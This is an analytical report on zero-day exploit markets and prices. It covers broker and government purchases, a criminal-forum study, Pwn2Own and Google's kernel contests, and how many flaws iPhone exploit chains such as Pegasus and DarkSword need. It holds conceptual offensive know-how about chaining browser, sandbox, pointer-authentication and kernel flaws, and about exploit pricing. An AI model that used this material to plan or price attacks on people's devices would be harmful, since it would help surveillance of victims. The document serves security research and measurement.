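After the December 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI went to court to make Apple help unlock one attacker's iPhone. It dropped the case in March 2016 after an outside firm offered a way in. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said at a public hearing that the FBI had paid $900,000 (Tucker, 2017, *Sen. Feinstein cites fee she says FBI paid for hacking tool*). The FBI considered the figure classified and did not confirm it. Its director had earlier hinted at a sum of at least $1.3 million.

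A 2021 *Washington Post* investigation also put the price at $900,000 and named the seller as the Australian firm Azimuth Security. According to 9to5Mac's summary, Azimuth's Mark Dowd had already found one exploit, and his colleague David Wang added two more and wrote software that rapidly tried every passcode.

The attack required physical access to the phone, yet the FBI paid nearly twice the $500,000 that Zerodium was then regularly offering for a remote takeover of an iPhone. The urgency of a terrorism case probably explains more of the price than the phone's security. A source told Vice that the tool was a "one-off".

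### The L3Harris thefts

The American defence contractor L3Harris owns Trenchant, a maker of hacking tools formed from Azimuth and another Australian firm. Peter Williams, who became Trenchant's general manager, stole at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* gives three of the contract prices from court papers: about $240,000 for the first exploit in April 2022, $2 million for another in December 2023, and $500,000 for one in June 2025. The last contract provided for $300,000 at once and two later payments of $100,000 each.

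The $2 million contract matched a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier, so a broker's public offer can lead to a contract at the advertised price. The contracts promised up to $4 million in total, but Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zetter Zero Day notes that the court papers describe this sum as upfront payments, so he may have received more.

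The $1.3 million averages $162,500 per component. *Confirmed Historical Prices* compares this with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and concludes that the advertised maximum was 124 times what the firm paid. This exaggerates the gap, because the $20 million was for a full chain, while Williams sold components. At least one instalment was also not yet due when the FBI confronted him in August 2025.

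These prices are weak evidence of what the tools cost to build, because Williams had stolen them. He told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million to his employer. The court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million in addition to an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer*.

### An iPhone chain for $17,000

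In April 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies recorded a very different price in *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026), which describes a dark-web advert for an exploit chain against iOS 26.4.1. The seller claimed that the chain escaped the sandbox, worked 95% of the time on clean installations and could extract messages, photos and stored passwords. The seller asked $17,000 for exclusive rights and between $900 and $3,000 for a shared copy.

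At about the same time, Crowdfense was advertising at least $5 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, roughly 300 times the $17,000 asking price. The seller of the $17,000 chain didn't make clear whether the victim had to do anything, so the two products may differ. Even so, anyone who bought a genuine chain for $17,000 could hope to resell it to a broker at a large profit, or report the flaws to Apple for a substantial reward. The seller was most likely lying or offering old code for flaws that Apple had already fixed. Even Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit.

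Unlike a confirmed sale, an unverified advert puts no upper bound on the cost of breaking into an iPhone.

### Allodi's study of a Russian criminal market

These sales don't show whether a higher price means fewer people get hacked. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) examined that question on a Russian criminal forum, which Allodi calls RuMarket to protect his cover.

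Allodi and his colleagues first joined the forum in 2011, when anyone could register. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the administrators expelled inactive users and began vetting applicants. Allodi had no contacts inside, so he spent more than six months building a reputation on affiliated forums, posting in Russian and avoiding any discussion of hacking. The administrators readmitted him in 2014, and he could then read the whole history of adverts and prices.

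Allodi searched the forum's adverts from July 2010 to April 2017 for the catalogue numbers that identify publicly known flaws, and found 194 discussion threads. After discarding sellers whom the forum had banned or exposed as cheats, he had 38 packages containing 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software. Some packages were standalone exploits, and some were malware with exploits built in. Others were exploit kits, which are web servers that attack any visitor whom a customer redirects to them. Customers rent the kits, so he counted three weeks' rent as the price.

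| Type of package | Number | Lowest price | Median | Mean | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit | 6 | $150 | $400 | $694 | $2,000 |
| Malware | 6 | $420 | $1,250 | $1,735 | $4,000 |
| Standalone exploit | 26 | $100 | $3,000 | $2,973 | $8,000 |
| All | 38 | $100 | $1,500 | $2,417 | $8,000 |

These are asking prices, but most sellers used the forum's escrow service, and about half the adverts Allodi checked that identified a known flaw showed signs of a sale. Over the period, kits became cheaper and malware packages more expensive. Allodi (2018) says in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* that standalone exploits were clearly becoming more expensive too, but the trend in his 2017 analysis was not statistically significant.

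To measure harm, Allodi used records from the antivirus company Symantec of which flaws criminals were attacking on a large scale. He included only the 78 exploits that had been on the forum for at least a year, which gave Symantec time to notice them. Symantec had recorded large-scale attacks for 66 of the 78. He then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. Leaving out a term for differences between sellers, his fullest model is:

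log(odds of large-scale attack) = 6.75 + 1.10 × log(replies) − 1.01 × log(price) − 2.41 × (1 if the flaw is not critical, otherwise 0)

"Replies" is the number of responses to the advert, a measure of buyers' interest. The price coefficient of −1.01 means that doubling the price roughly halves the odds (2^−1.01 ≈ 0.5). For example, 66 out of 78 is 85%, or odds of 5.5 to 1. If the package containing an exploit with those odds cost twice as much and nothing else changed, the exploit's odds would fall to 2.75 to 1, or 73%. At ten times the price, its chance would be about 35%.

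The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.44 gives a 95% confidence interval of a 9% to 73% cut in the odds when the price doubles. Only 12 of the exploits had not been used on a large scale, and many shared a package and therefore a price. Allodi got a similar result when he averaged the data for each flaw, which reduces the effect of counting the same flaw several times.

This is the best direct evidence linking exploit prices to harm, because it matches prices in a working market to attacks that a separate company recorded. The proposed explanation is also plausible. Criminals who attack the public at random want a profit, so a more expensive exploit attracts fewer of them.

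As Allodi acknowledges, the study shows a correlation, which could have other causes. A seller who wants only a few trusted customers may charge more, and those few will attack fewer people whatever they paid. Kits are both cheap to rent and designed for mass attacks, so they may explain part of the correlation. The regression doesn't control for package type, though Allodi found no significant interaction when he broke the data down by type.

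The result may not apply to government buyers. RuMarket's sellers dealt almost entirely in N-days, and the most expensive package cost $8,000, less than a six-hundredth of what Crowdfense offers for an iPhone chain. Spy agencies also start with a target and look for an exploit that works on it, whereas criminal gangs use the exploits they have on whoever is vulnerable. Allodi limits his conclusions to untargeted attacks. The FBI was willing to pay $900,000 to unlock one phone, which suggests that doubling the price would not have halved its interest.

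### The cost per victim

Wider reuse of an exploit can cancel out a rise in its price. A $5 million exploit chain used on 500 people costs $10,000 per person, excluding the cost of running each attack. If better defences push the price up to $10 million but the buyer uses the chain on 5,000 people, the cost per person falls to $2,000. The risk of discovery is the main limit on reuse, because every additional attack gives someone another chance to notice the exploit and get the flaw fixed.

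Resale further spreads the cost of an exploit among buyers. Williams learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. Several groups of attackers also reused the iPhone exploit kit DarkSword.

Spyware companies spread the cost of exploits over many attacks. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reproduces a 2016 price list from NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware. A government paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to target ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone in total. It could then add a hundred more targets for $800,000, which is only $8,000 each.

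Dark Reading's *It's Cheap to Exploit Software* puts the cost of hacking a typical, up-to-date iPhone user at no more than $65,000, and close to nothing for someone who has skipped an important update. The essay doesn't explain the $65,000 figure, but it may come from NSO's $650,000 fee for ten phones, since it is exactly a tenth of that. If so, it leaves out the installation fee and is eight times what a large customer paid for each extra target. The essay also gives an asking price of up to $8 million for an iPhone exploit. A buyer who paid $8 million would need to attack about 123 people to bring the cost down to $65,000 each.

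The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged its customers per victim from the start. The US Justice Department says that China's security and police ministries paid i-Soon about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. According to the department's indictment, i-Soon charged extra to analyse the contents. Because customers paid only for successes, the fee had to cover failed attempts as well as the company's profit.

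For someone worried about being spied on, this kind of fee is more informative than the price of an exploit because it covers whatever method worked, including tricking the owner, and already reflects any reuse of tools. But it only buys access to an inbox, which may hold much less than a phone. The range overlaps with the $65,000 iPhone estimate, so a spy who only wants someone's correspondence may have little reason to attack the phone.

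### What a price index would need

Statisticians measure inflation by following the price of the same goods over time. This is hard to do with exploits because each one is different and most stop working once the maker fixes the flaw. Toropov's three Flash sales come closest to a series in these records because they had the same seller, buyer and target, and similar terms. His price fell by 13% in eighteen months. Flash may have become easier to exploit, or Toropov may have been giving a regular customer a better deal.

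An index would need the details of each sale:

- the date and the exact product and version
- what the exploit does, how reliably it works and whether the victim has to do anything
- whether the buyer has exclusive rights
- every payment the buyer actually made, including instalments and support
- how long the exploit kept working

With data on enough sales, an analyst could estimate how much each feature adds to an exploit's price and then check whether exploits with similar features had become more expensive. Statisticians already do this for computers, whose features also change from year to year. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that brokers take a commission of about 15% to 17%, so the analyst would also have to choose whether to track what the buyer pays or what the developer receives.

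To tell whether higher prices reflect harder targets or richer buyers, the analyst would also need to know how many exploits sold and how many did not. Records of the time developers spent, including on failed projects, would be better still, because they would directly measure the cost of making an exploit.

The publicly known sales can show whether an advertised price is believable, but they are far from enough to show how quickly phones are becoming harder to attack. The Hacking Team emails, the FBI's purchase and the Williams case document 13 sales over about twelve years, with individual prices for only eight. Those prices may not be typical, because Hacking Team was a second-tier spyware firm, the FBI was in a hurry and Williams was selling exploits he had stolen. Brokers and the governments that buy from them hold much better data. A large buyer could publish the median price it paid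 for each type of exploit after a few years' delay without identifying any flaw.

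## Pwn2Own and standing exploit contests

Hacking contests publish much of what brokers keep secret, including the product, the prize and whether the attack worked. The best known is Pwn2Own, which began in 2007 at a security conference in Vancouver. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), now owned by Trend Micro, runs the contest. ZDI buys vulnerabilities and reports them to the products' makers.

### How the contest works

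ZDI publishes a list of targets and prizes about two months before each contest. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) listed 31 targets in ten categories for the May contest. The prize for a Chrome exploit was $75,000 if it ran code inside the renderer, the sandboxed process that displays web pages, and $175,000 if it also escaped the sandbox. Every target runs the latest, fully patched software, and the flaws used must be unknown to both the maker and ZDI.

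Teams draw lots to decide the order. The Zero Day Initiative's rules give each team three ten-minute attempts within half an hour. The time limit applies only to running a finished exploit, so a break-in that takes seconds on stage may have taken months to prepare.

The draw affects the pay, because later winners against the same target get less. In Berlin, five teams in turn gained higher privileges on Windows 11. The first earned $30,000, the next two $15,000 each and the last two $7,500 each. ZDI also pays less for a "collision", an entry that uses a flaw somebody has already reported. One team used known flaws to take over LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, and earned $8,000 of a possible $40,000.

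Winners give ZDI their exploit and a written explanation, and ZDI passes both to the vendor of the affected product. The vendor then has 90 days to release a fix before ZDI publishes the details, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

### Browser results since 2007

In 2007 and 2008 the targets were whole laptops, and the winners earned $10,000 for breaking into Apple's through Safari. From 2009, ZDI made individual browsers the targets. The table shows whether anyone broke each browser with a new flaw at the main spring contest. A dash means the browser was not a separate target or did not yet exist.

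| Year | Chrome | Safari | Firefox | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | – | yes | – | – |
| 2009–2010 | no | yes | yes | – |
| 2011 | no | yes | no | – |
| 2012–2013 | yes | no | yes | – |
| 2014–2015 | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 2016 | with a known flaw | yes | – | yes |
| 2017–2019 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2020 | no | yes | no | no |
| 2021 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2022 | no | yes | yes | no |
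| 2023 | no | no | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2025 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2026 | no | no | no | yes |

When nobody exploits a target at Pwn2Own, a team may have tried and failed, as with Chrome in 2017, or nobody may have tried, as with Chrome in 2019. News reports often treat the two as equivalent.

The organiser's posts allow a fuller count for 2026. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists every registered entry, and Childs's posts on the first two days give the outcomes for browsers.

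| Browser | Prize, renderer only | Top prize | Entries | Withdrew | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $75,000 | $175,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge | $75,000 | $175,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safari | $75,000 | $175,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Firefox | $50,000 | $100,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only Orange Tsai of the Taiwanese security firm DEVCORE succeeded, combining four flaws to escape the Edge sandbox and earning $175,000. Childs reported on the last day that the contest had paid $1,298,250 in total for 47 zero-days.

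### The case that browsers have become harder to break

Browsers were once the main attraction of Pwn2Own, but in Berlin they drew six of the 49 entries, even though ZDI had just raised every browser prize. One of the six worked, compared with 35 of the 43 entries against other targets, counting those that used known flaws.

The choices teams made within the contest are more persuasive than the trend over time, because the date, the rules and the pool of contestants were the same. Eleven entries targeted coding agents, AI programs that write and run software, for top prizes of $30,000 or $40,000. Nobody tried Chrome, though the prize for exploiting the renderer alone was $75,000. If teams choose targets by weighing prize money against effort, they must have expected Chrome to take a lot more work.

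The prizes are weaker evidence, because ZDI and its co-sponsors set them. The top Chrome prize was $100,000 in 2013 and fell to $75,000 in 2015. Adjusted for inflation, the 2026 prize is only about a quarter higher than in 2013. Prizes can also fall when nobody has won them. In 2025 ZDI offered $1 million for a zero-click attack on WhatsApp, but no team demonstrated one, and the prize fell to $300,000 in 2026.

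### Better offers elsewhere

A team with a working exploit will compare the prize with what it could earn by selling the exploit. Suppose two teams have a full Chrome exploit. Whoever draws the first turn wins $175,000 and the other wins half, so each team's expected prize is about $131,000. If there is also a one-in-five chance that a fix or a prior report makes the exploit worthless before the contest, the expected prize falls to about $105,000. Crowdfense advertises $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome. Even if it paid only a tenth of that, $150,000, the team would earn more by selling.

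Exploits for coding agents have no published market comparable to the one for Chrome exploits, so the lack of Chrome entries in Berlin could reflect the open-market price of Chrome exploits as much as the difficulty of making them.

Chrome's early record shows how much the size of the prize can matter. Nobody broke Chrome at Pwn2Own from 2009 to 2011, when the prize offered rose from $5,000 to $20,000. In 2012 Google ran its own contest, Pwnium, alongside Pwn2Own, with prizes of up to $60,000 for Chrome. Two people won the full amount, and Vupen, the firm Chaouki Bekrar ran before Zerodium, broke Chrome at Pwn2Own in the same week. Chrome had presumably not become weaker in a year, so the people who could break it had either not entered for $20,000 or not done the work.

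Vupen also kept its sandbox escape for its customers, which the rules then allowed. Bekrar told *Forbes* that he would not share it with Google even for $1 million. If disclosure had been compulsory, as it is now, no browser prize that ZDI has offered would have persuaded Vupen to enter that exploit.

### China stops its researchers from competing

Chinese teams from companies such as Tencent and Qihoo 360 dominated Pwn2Own in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 the Chinese government stopped its researchers from taking part in contests abroad. Pwn2Own's spring payout fell from $833,000 in 2017 to $267,000 in 2018. Because the competitors had changed, the drop is not good evidence that software became more secure.

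The researchers kept finding exploits and showed them at a new Chinese contest, the Tianfu Cup. Nobody attempted Chrome at Pwn2Own in March 2019, but two teams broke it at the Tianfu Cup that November. The versions differed, but someone could probably have broken Chrome in March too.

The ban permanently breaks the series. Browser results from 2018 onward come from a smaller population of attackers than earlier results, so a fall in successes between the two periods can't be attributed to better browsers.

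### New categories, late fixes and collisions

ZDI changes the targets every year. In Berlin, the number of zero-days rose from 28 in 2025 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*) to 47 in 2026, while total prize money rose by only a fifth. The average payment per flaw therefore fell by 28%, from about $38,500 to $27,600. This doesn't necessarily mean that flaws became cheaper to find, because ZDI had added several categories of AI product with prizes of $20,000 to $40,000. ZDI also left Firefox out in 2016, so the blank for that year in the table doesn't reflect how secure Firefox was.

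Makers can defeat an entry by releasing a fix just before the contest, and a team can lose months of work. The fix improves the product but may barely change how hard the next flaw is to find. Teams withdrew three of the six browser entries in Berlin, compared with two of the other 43. Childs doesn't give their reasons, which could include fixes, unreliable exploits or better offers.

Collisions provide some information about how many flaws remain, which prize totals don't. Ten of the 36 successful entries in Berlin used at least one flaw somebody already knew about, including all four against Anthropic's coding tools. When separate teams keep finding the same flaw, either few are left or that one is much easier to find than the rest. An analyst could use the overlap to estimate how many remain, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking some fish and seeing how many they catch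 again. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but software flaws vary widely in this respect, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

### Did Berlin turn entrants away?

Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reported that the contest had run out of places for the first time. A researcher known as Ryotkak said he had spent three weeks trying to register. A group called xchglabs had 86 flaws ready in products from Nvidia, Docker and others, and began reporting them directly to the makers. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) repeated a claim by the account International Cyber Digest that several teams could not get a time slot.

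The central claim is credible because the organiser has more or less confirmed it. In July, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) announced new entry rules in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) because of the "overwhelming amount of registrations and last-minute entries" for Berlin. The details are less certain. Hackread says that ZDI closed registration early on 7 May, but the published rules had set that date as the deadline. It also says that dozens of rejected researchers were releasing their findings, but ZDI hasn't given the number of people it refused in its posts.

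Nobody officially broke Firefox in Berlin, but Hackread reports that ggwhyp, one of the researchers without a place, publicly demonstrated an exploit that took over Firefox on Windows and opened the calculator. An analyst relying on the contest results would have counted Firefox as unbroken even though a working attack existed that month.

Hackread also warned that reports from rejected researchers could lead makers to fix flaws that the remaining contestants planned to use. Such fixes may explain the two Firefox withdrawals, though no one involved has said so.

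### Nobody entered, or nobody could

The next contest, in Cork in October 2026, had stricter entry rules. ZDI required contestants to have earned at least $15,000 from it in the past, with exceptions for up to ten newcomers, and capped registrations at 80. The contest paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). The previous year's event paid $1,024,750 for 73 zero-days (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*).

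The Cork contest allows an unusually good comparison between phones because the Zero Day Initiative set the same $300,000 prize for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10 and Apple's iPhone 17, through a web page or a short-range or mobile radio link. Antipov (2026), in *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн*, reports that three teams attacked the Pixel on the last day, earning $300,000, $150,000 and $112,500. No team registered for the iPhone.

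Several common explanations for an empty category don't apply here. The prizes and rules were the same for the iPhone and the Pixel. ZDI had more than 60 entries, so it had room for more. Owners of either kind of exploit would have had reason to sell elsewhere, since Crowdfense offers at least $5 million for a zero-click chain on each phone. Apple had also built a new hardware defence against memory corruption into the iPhone 17. The Cork contest is therefore decent evidence that an iPhone exploit was harder to produce than a Pixel one for the people who compete at Pwn2Own.

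It is much weaker evidence about everyone else. Only 29 teams took part, and teams specialise, so a few people with years of Android experience could account for the whole difference. Anyone who could attack an iPhone but had no history with ZDI would have needed one of the ten newcomer places, and a government contractor would not have entered.

The Samsung Galaxy S26 is more informative than the iPhone because contestants broke it. Antipov counts seven successful attacks, for which the full prize was $50,000. In Schechter's terms, each is a sale, so someone was willing to hand over a working Galaxy exploit for $50,000 or less. That is an upper bound on the cost of the access ZDI required, which is less access than Crowdfense requires for its $5 million. Nobody entered the iPhone category, so its result is censored and gives at best a $300,000 lower bound on the cost for teams that considered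 entering.

A category with no entries one year can also attract one later. ZDI added a category for attacks through a phone's USB port in 2025, and nobody entered. In 2026 a researcher from the South Korean university KAIST registered an attack against the Pixel 10. That interest in the USB port doesn't mean Pixels had become easier to attack.

ZDI could make its empty categories more useful by publishing how many applicants it refused for each target and why teams withdrew. It could also ask every entrant how many weeks the exploit took. An increase from six weeks to six months for the same result would be far better evidence of hardening than a larger prize.

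### Google's standing contests

Google runs contests that avoid some of these problems by staying open all year. In these "capture the flag" contests, Google hides a secret file on a computer, and the contestant proves a break-in by reading it. In kernelCTF, the contestant starts with an ordinary user's access to a Linux computer and has to take over the kernel, the core of the operating system. In v8CTF, the contestant attacks V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

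kernelCTF grew out of an earlier Google programme, kCTF, which began paying for Linux exploits in 2020. Google raised the maximum reward to about $50,000 in 2021, $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,337 in August 2022. By June 2023 it had paid $1.8 million in total.

The August 2022 change made the contest useful for measurement. Google offered an extra $21,000 for an exploit that also worked on a special build of Linux with experimental mitigations that made it harder to turn memory errors into control of the kernel. One mitigation stopped the kernel from reusing the address of freed memory for a different kind of object, a step that many exploits needed. Google expected the mitigations to hinder 10 of the 13 exploits it had received over the previous year.

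The extra payment helps estimate how much the mitigations alone add to the cost of an attack. If someone adapts a standard Linux exploit to the special build for the extra $21,000, the added work probably cost them no more than that. Pwn2Own prizes can't provide this estimate, because they cover the whole attack on targets with all their defences on.

Google reported the results in June 2023, after 42 submissions. In the previous year, 60% of submissions had attacked io_uring, a part of Linux that speeds up reading and writing data, and Google had paid about $1 million in rewards for them. Every exploit that got past the mitigations used a flaw in io_uring.

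This suggests that the mitigations worked better against flaws elsewhere in the kernel, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many exploits succeeded. If the mitigations worked equally well across components, each successful exploit would have had a 60% chance of using io_uring. The chance that every successful exploit used it would then be 22% with three successes and below 1% with ten.

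Google responded by disabling io_uring on its production servers and in ChromeOS, its laptop operating system. It also blocked Android apps from using io_uring. In this case the contest helped defenders most by showing them which code to remove, and the mitigations helped less.

v8CTF, which opened in October 2023, separates the cost of finding a flaw from the cost of exploiting it. It pays $10,000 for an exploit against the version of V8 that Google is running, and the flaw may already be public. Someone who finds a new flaw can claim the ordinary Chrome bounty as well. If exploits for known flaws stop arriving while people keep reporting new flaws, exploitation has probably become harder. At Pwn2Own both kinds of work are part of one prize, so a missing entry could mean a failure at either.

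### Why this is closer to an experiment

Google comes close to a controlled experiment by making two builds of the same kernel available at the same time. A new broker, a Chinese law or a change in the exchange rate would affect both builds, so none of these could easily explain a difference between them. Anyone comparing Chrome in 2013 with Chrome in 2026 has to account for all of these factors.

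The design still depends on who chooses to enter. If 20 people break the standard build and five go on to break the protected one, the other 15 may have tried and failed, or they may have decided that $21,000 wasn't worth another month's work. Google receives no submission in either case, so it can't tell which happened. ZDI has the same problem with Chrome.

kernelCTF has its own shortage of places as well. For each new release of the standard kernel, only the first successful team earns the reward, and by 2025 teams were racing to submit within seconds of a release becoming available. A count of winners would therefore miss everyone who had a working exploit and a slower script.

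Google could close most of the remaining gap by paying exploit developers by the hour and randomly assigning each one to a kernel with or without a given mitigation. All of them would start from the same known flaw. The difference in hours between the two groups would measure how much work the mitigation adds for an attacker. Developers who ran out of time would still count, because Google would know how long they had tried.

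## How many bugs it takes to compromise a phone or browser

Google's kernel contest can put a price on a single mitigation. The nearest equivalent for a whole phone is the number of separate flaws an attacker needs to take control of it. Investigators can count these flaws whenever they catch an attack, and the number doesn't depend on what anyone paid. On iPhones, it has risen from one in 2007 to five in DarkSword, an exploit chain that several groups of attackers used in 2025 and 2026.

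### The layers between a web page and the phone

An attack through Safari begins with a JavaScript program on a malicious page. A flaw in how the browser manages memory can let that program read and change other data in the same process.

The attacker then wants to run their own code in that process. Programs keep the addresses of their instructions in memory, and on older phones an attacker could redirect a program by overwriting one of these addresses. In 2018 Apple began building pointer authentication into iPhone chips. The processor signs the addresses with a secret key and checks the signature before using them, so the attacker needs another flaw to get past the check.

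The attacker must next escape Safari's sandboxes. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), the DarkSword chain uses one flaw to move from the process that displays the page into the one that handles graphics, and another to move from there into a system service with wider permissions. One more flaw, in the kernel, gives it access to the rest of the phone.

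Some attackers also have to defeat Apple's Page Protection Layer, or the Secure Page Table Monitor on newer phones. These protections stop an attacker from running unsigned code even after the attacker has compromised the kernel.

### Six attacks under one counting rule

The count includes every distinct flaw that one attack on one phone needs, from first contact until the attacker can run spyware with control of the kernel. A bypass of pointer authentication counts as one flaw, even if it has no CVE number.

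In 2007 Charlie Miller and two colleagues took over the first iPhone with a single flaw in Safari. Programs on that phone ran with full privileges, so they didn't need a second flaw. By 2010 iPhones had a sandbox, and a website by the developer known as comex needed two flaws to take over the phone, one in the handling of fonts in PDF files and one in the kernel. Owners visited the site to remove Apple's restrictions, but a spy could have used the same method.

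The first known case of a spy using this method came in August 2016. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about tortured prisoners. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, where researchers opened the link on an iPhone and watched spyware install itself. *The Million Dollar Dissident* (Citizen Lab, 2016) identifies the spyware as NSO Group's Pegasus and lists the three flaws it exploited: one in the browser engine, one that revealed the kernel's location in memory, and one that gave control of the kernel.

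Operation Triangulation, which the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023, began with an invisible iMessage. Larin (2023), in *Operation Triangulation*, describes four bugs: a flaw in font handling, a bypass of pointer authentication, a kernel flaw, and a flaw in an undocumented hardware feature that defeated the Page Protection Layer.

Coruna is an exploit kit with 23 exploits in five chains, covering iOS versions from 2019 to 2023. Going by the version ranges in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), an attack on a phone running iOS 16.5 would need five exploits: one each for the browser, pointer authentication, the sandbox, the kernel and the Page Protection Layer. DarkSword also needs five, but two are for sandboxes and none is for the Page Protection Layer.

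| Attack | Way in | Flaws one attack needs | Known zero-days among them | Total the investigators give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone, 2007 | web page | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| comex's website, 2010 | web page | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pegasus, 2016 | link in a text | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Operation Triangulation, 2023 | iMessage | 4 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Coruna on iOS 16.5 | web page | 5 | unclear | 23 exploits |
| DarkSword, 2025–26 | web page | 5 | 2 or 3 | 6 |

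By this rule, the chain grew from three flaws in Pegasus to five in DarkSword nine years later. Counting only zero-days would show no increase, since Pegasus used three and DarkSword used at most three.

Google counts six flaws in DarkSword, but each attack uses only five because two of them are alternatives. One gets into the browser on iOS 18.4 and 18.5, and the other does so on 18.6 and 18.7. Three of the six were zero-days when attackers used them, but that figure depends on when Google first saw the chain. By then Apple had fixed both kernel flaws in its newest release. If someone had used the chain against iOS 18.6 before that release, all five flaws would have been zero-days.

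The bug count for Operation Triangulation is even less settled. Kaspersky's *Operation Triangulation* lists four zero-days, while an earlier Kaspersky announcement lists five vulnerabilities, four of them zero-days. One of the four, a browser flaw, was not strictly necessary, because the attackers already had full control of the phone when they opened Safari in the background and used that flaw to break in again. The second break-in reused the kernel and hardware flaws, so counting every use of a numbered flaw gives six.

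The number of flaws an attacker needs also depends on the goal. DarkSword's first two flaws give control of the process that displays the page, the next two get the attacker out of Safari's sandboxes, and the fifth gives control of the kernel. The Pwn2Own entry that escaped Microsoft Edge's sandbox used four flaws, so it is comparable to DarkSword's first four, which also end in a sandbox escape.

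These counts don't measure how much work an attack took. The Triangulation attackers wrote two almost entirely different kernel exploits for the same flaws, and the first was about 11,000 lines long. Larin could not work out how they had learned of the hardware feature, which Apple's own software never uses. Finding it may have taken more work than finding several ordinary browser flaws. The table also includes only attacks that somebody caught or published, and these may not be typical.

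### The arithmetic of a chain

Long chains appeal to defenders because each added layer lowers the attacker's chance of having a complete attack. Suppose an attack needs a flaw in each of *n* layers, and the attacker has a usable flaw in any given layer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of having the full chain is *p*^*n*. If *p* is 50%, that chance is 50% for one layer, 12.5% for three and about 3% for five.

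The same formula gives the reliability of a finished chain. If each of six stages works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 53% of the time (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). To reach the 80% that Crowdfense looks for, each stage would have to work about 96% of the time in a six-stage chain, or about 93% in a three-stage chain.

An extra layer multiplies the attacker's chance of success by *p*, the probability that the attacker has a flaw in that layer, so the layer helps more when such flaws are rare. It removes a tenth of the attacker's successes if *p* is 90%, and nine-tenths if *p* is 10%.

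An attacker who finds a flaw can keep it while looking for the next, so the cost of a chain is the sum of the costs of its flaws. Suppose each attempt on a layer costs $100,000 and succeeds half the time. A flaw then costs $200,000 on average, so five cost $1 million, and a sixth layer raises the total by only 20%. If the maker instead fixes flaws so quickly that the attacker has to find all five in the same round of attempts, each round costs $500,000 and succeeds one time in 32, for an average of $16 million. Both chains need five flaws, so the sixteenfold difference comes entirely from how long the flaws stay usable.

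### Why the layers are not independent

The 3% figure is based on the assumption that success at one layer is independent of success at the next. But real attackers vary in skill and money. If half of them have a 90% chance at each layer and half have a 10% chance, the average is still 50%, but about 30% of attackers would have a full five-layer chain, nearly all of them from the skilled half. Multiplying the averages underestimates that share almost tenfold.

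The flaws are also related. Google describes four of DarkSword's six flaws as memory corruption and a fifth as a memory management error. A team that has learned to exploit such flaws in a browser will find it easier to exploit them in the kernel. The connection can help defenders too, since one Apple update fixed both flaws in DarkSword's last two stages.

One powerful flaw can also get an attacker past several defences. Triangulation's kernel flaw let the attackers read and write all of the phone's physical memory from an ordinary program, and Larin lists no separate flaw for escaping the sandbox. Pegasus in 2016 didn't use a separate sandbox flaw either, because the attackers could reach its kernel flaws from the browser. An attack can therefore need fewer flaws than the phone has defences, and the number it needs can fall from one year to the next even if Apple removes no defences.

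Attackers can sometimes avoid a layer of defense altogether. DarkSword's developers wrote the whole chain and its spyware in JavaScript. They never had to run unsigned program code, so they needed no flaw in the Page Protection Layer or its successor. Google notes that this took more sophistication elsewhere in the chain. The developers needed one fewer flaw but had to do more programming, so the number of flaws understates the effort behind the attack.

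Having spare exploits for each layer matters most. Coruna has two kernel exploits that cover iOS 16.5 and two bypasses of the Page Protection Layer that cover iOS 17.2, so blocking one of either pair would not have broken the chain. Suppose an attacker must get through five layers and has three independent candidate exploits for each, every one with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works on a given layer is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%, so the chance of a full chain is 51%, compared with 3% if the attacker had only one candidate per layer.

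When Apple fixed the browser flaw that the DarkSword exploit chain used on iOS 18.4, the chain's developers switched to a different browser flaw for later versions. They kept the other four of the chain's five parts, which were the pointer authentication bypass, two sandbox escapes and the kernel exploit.
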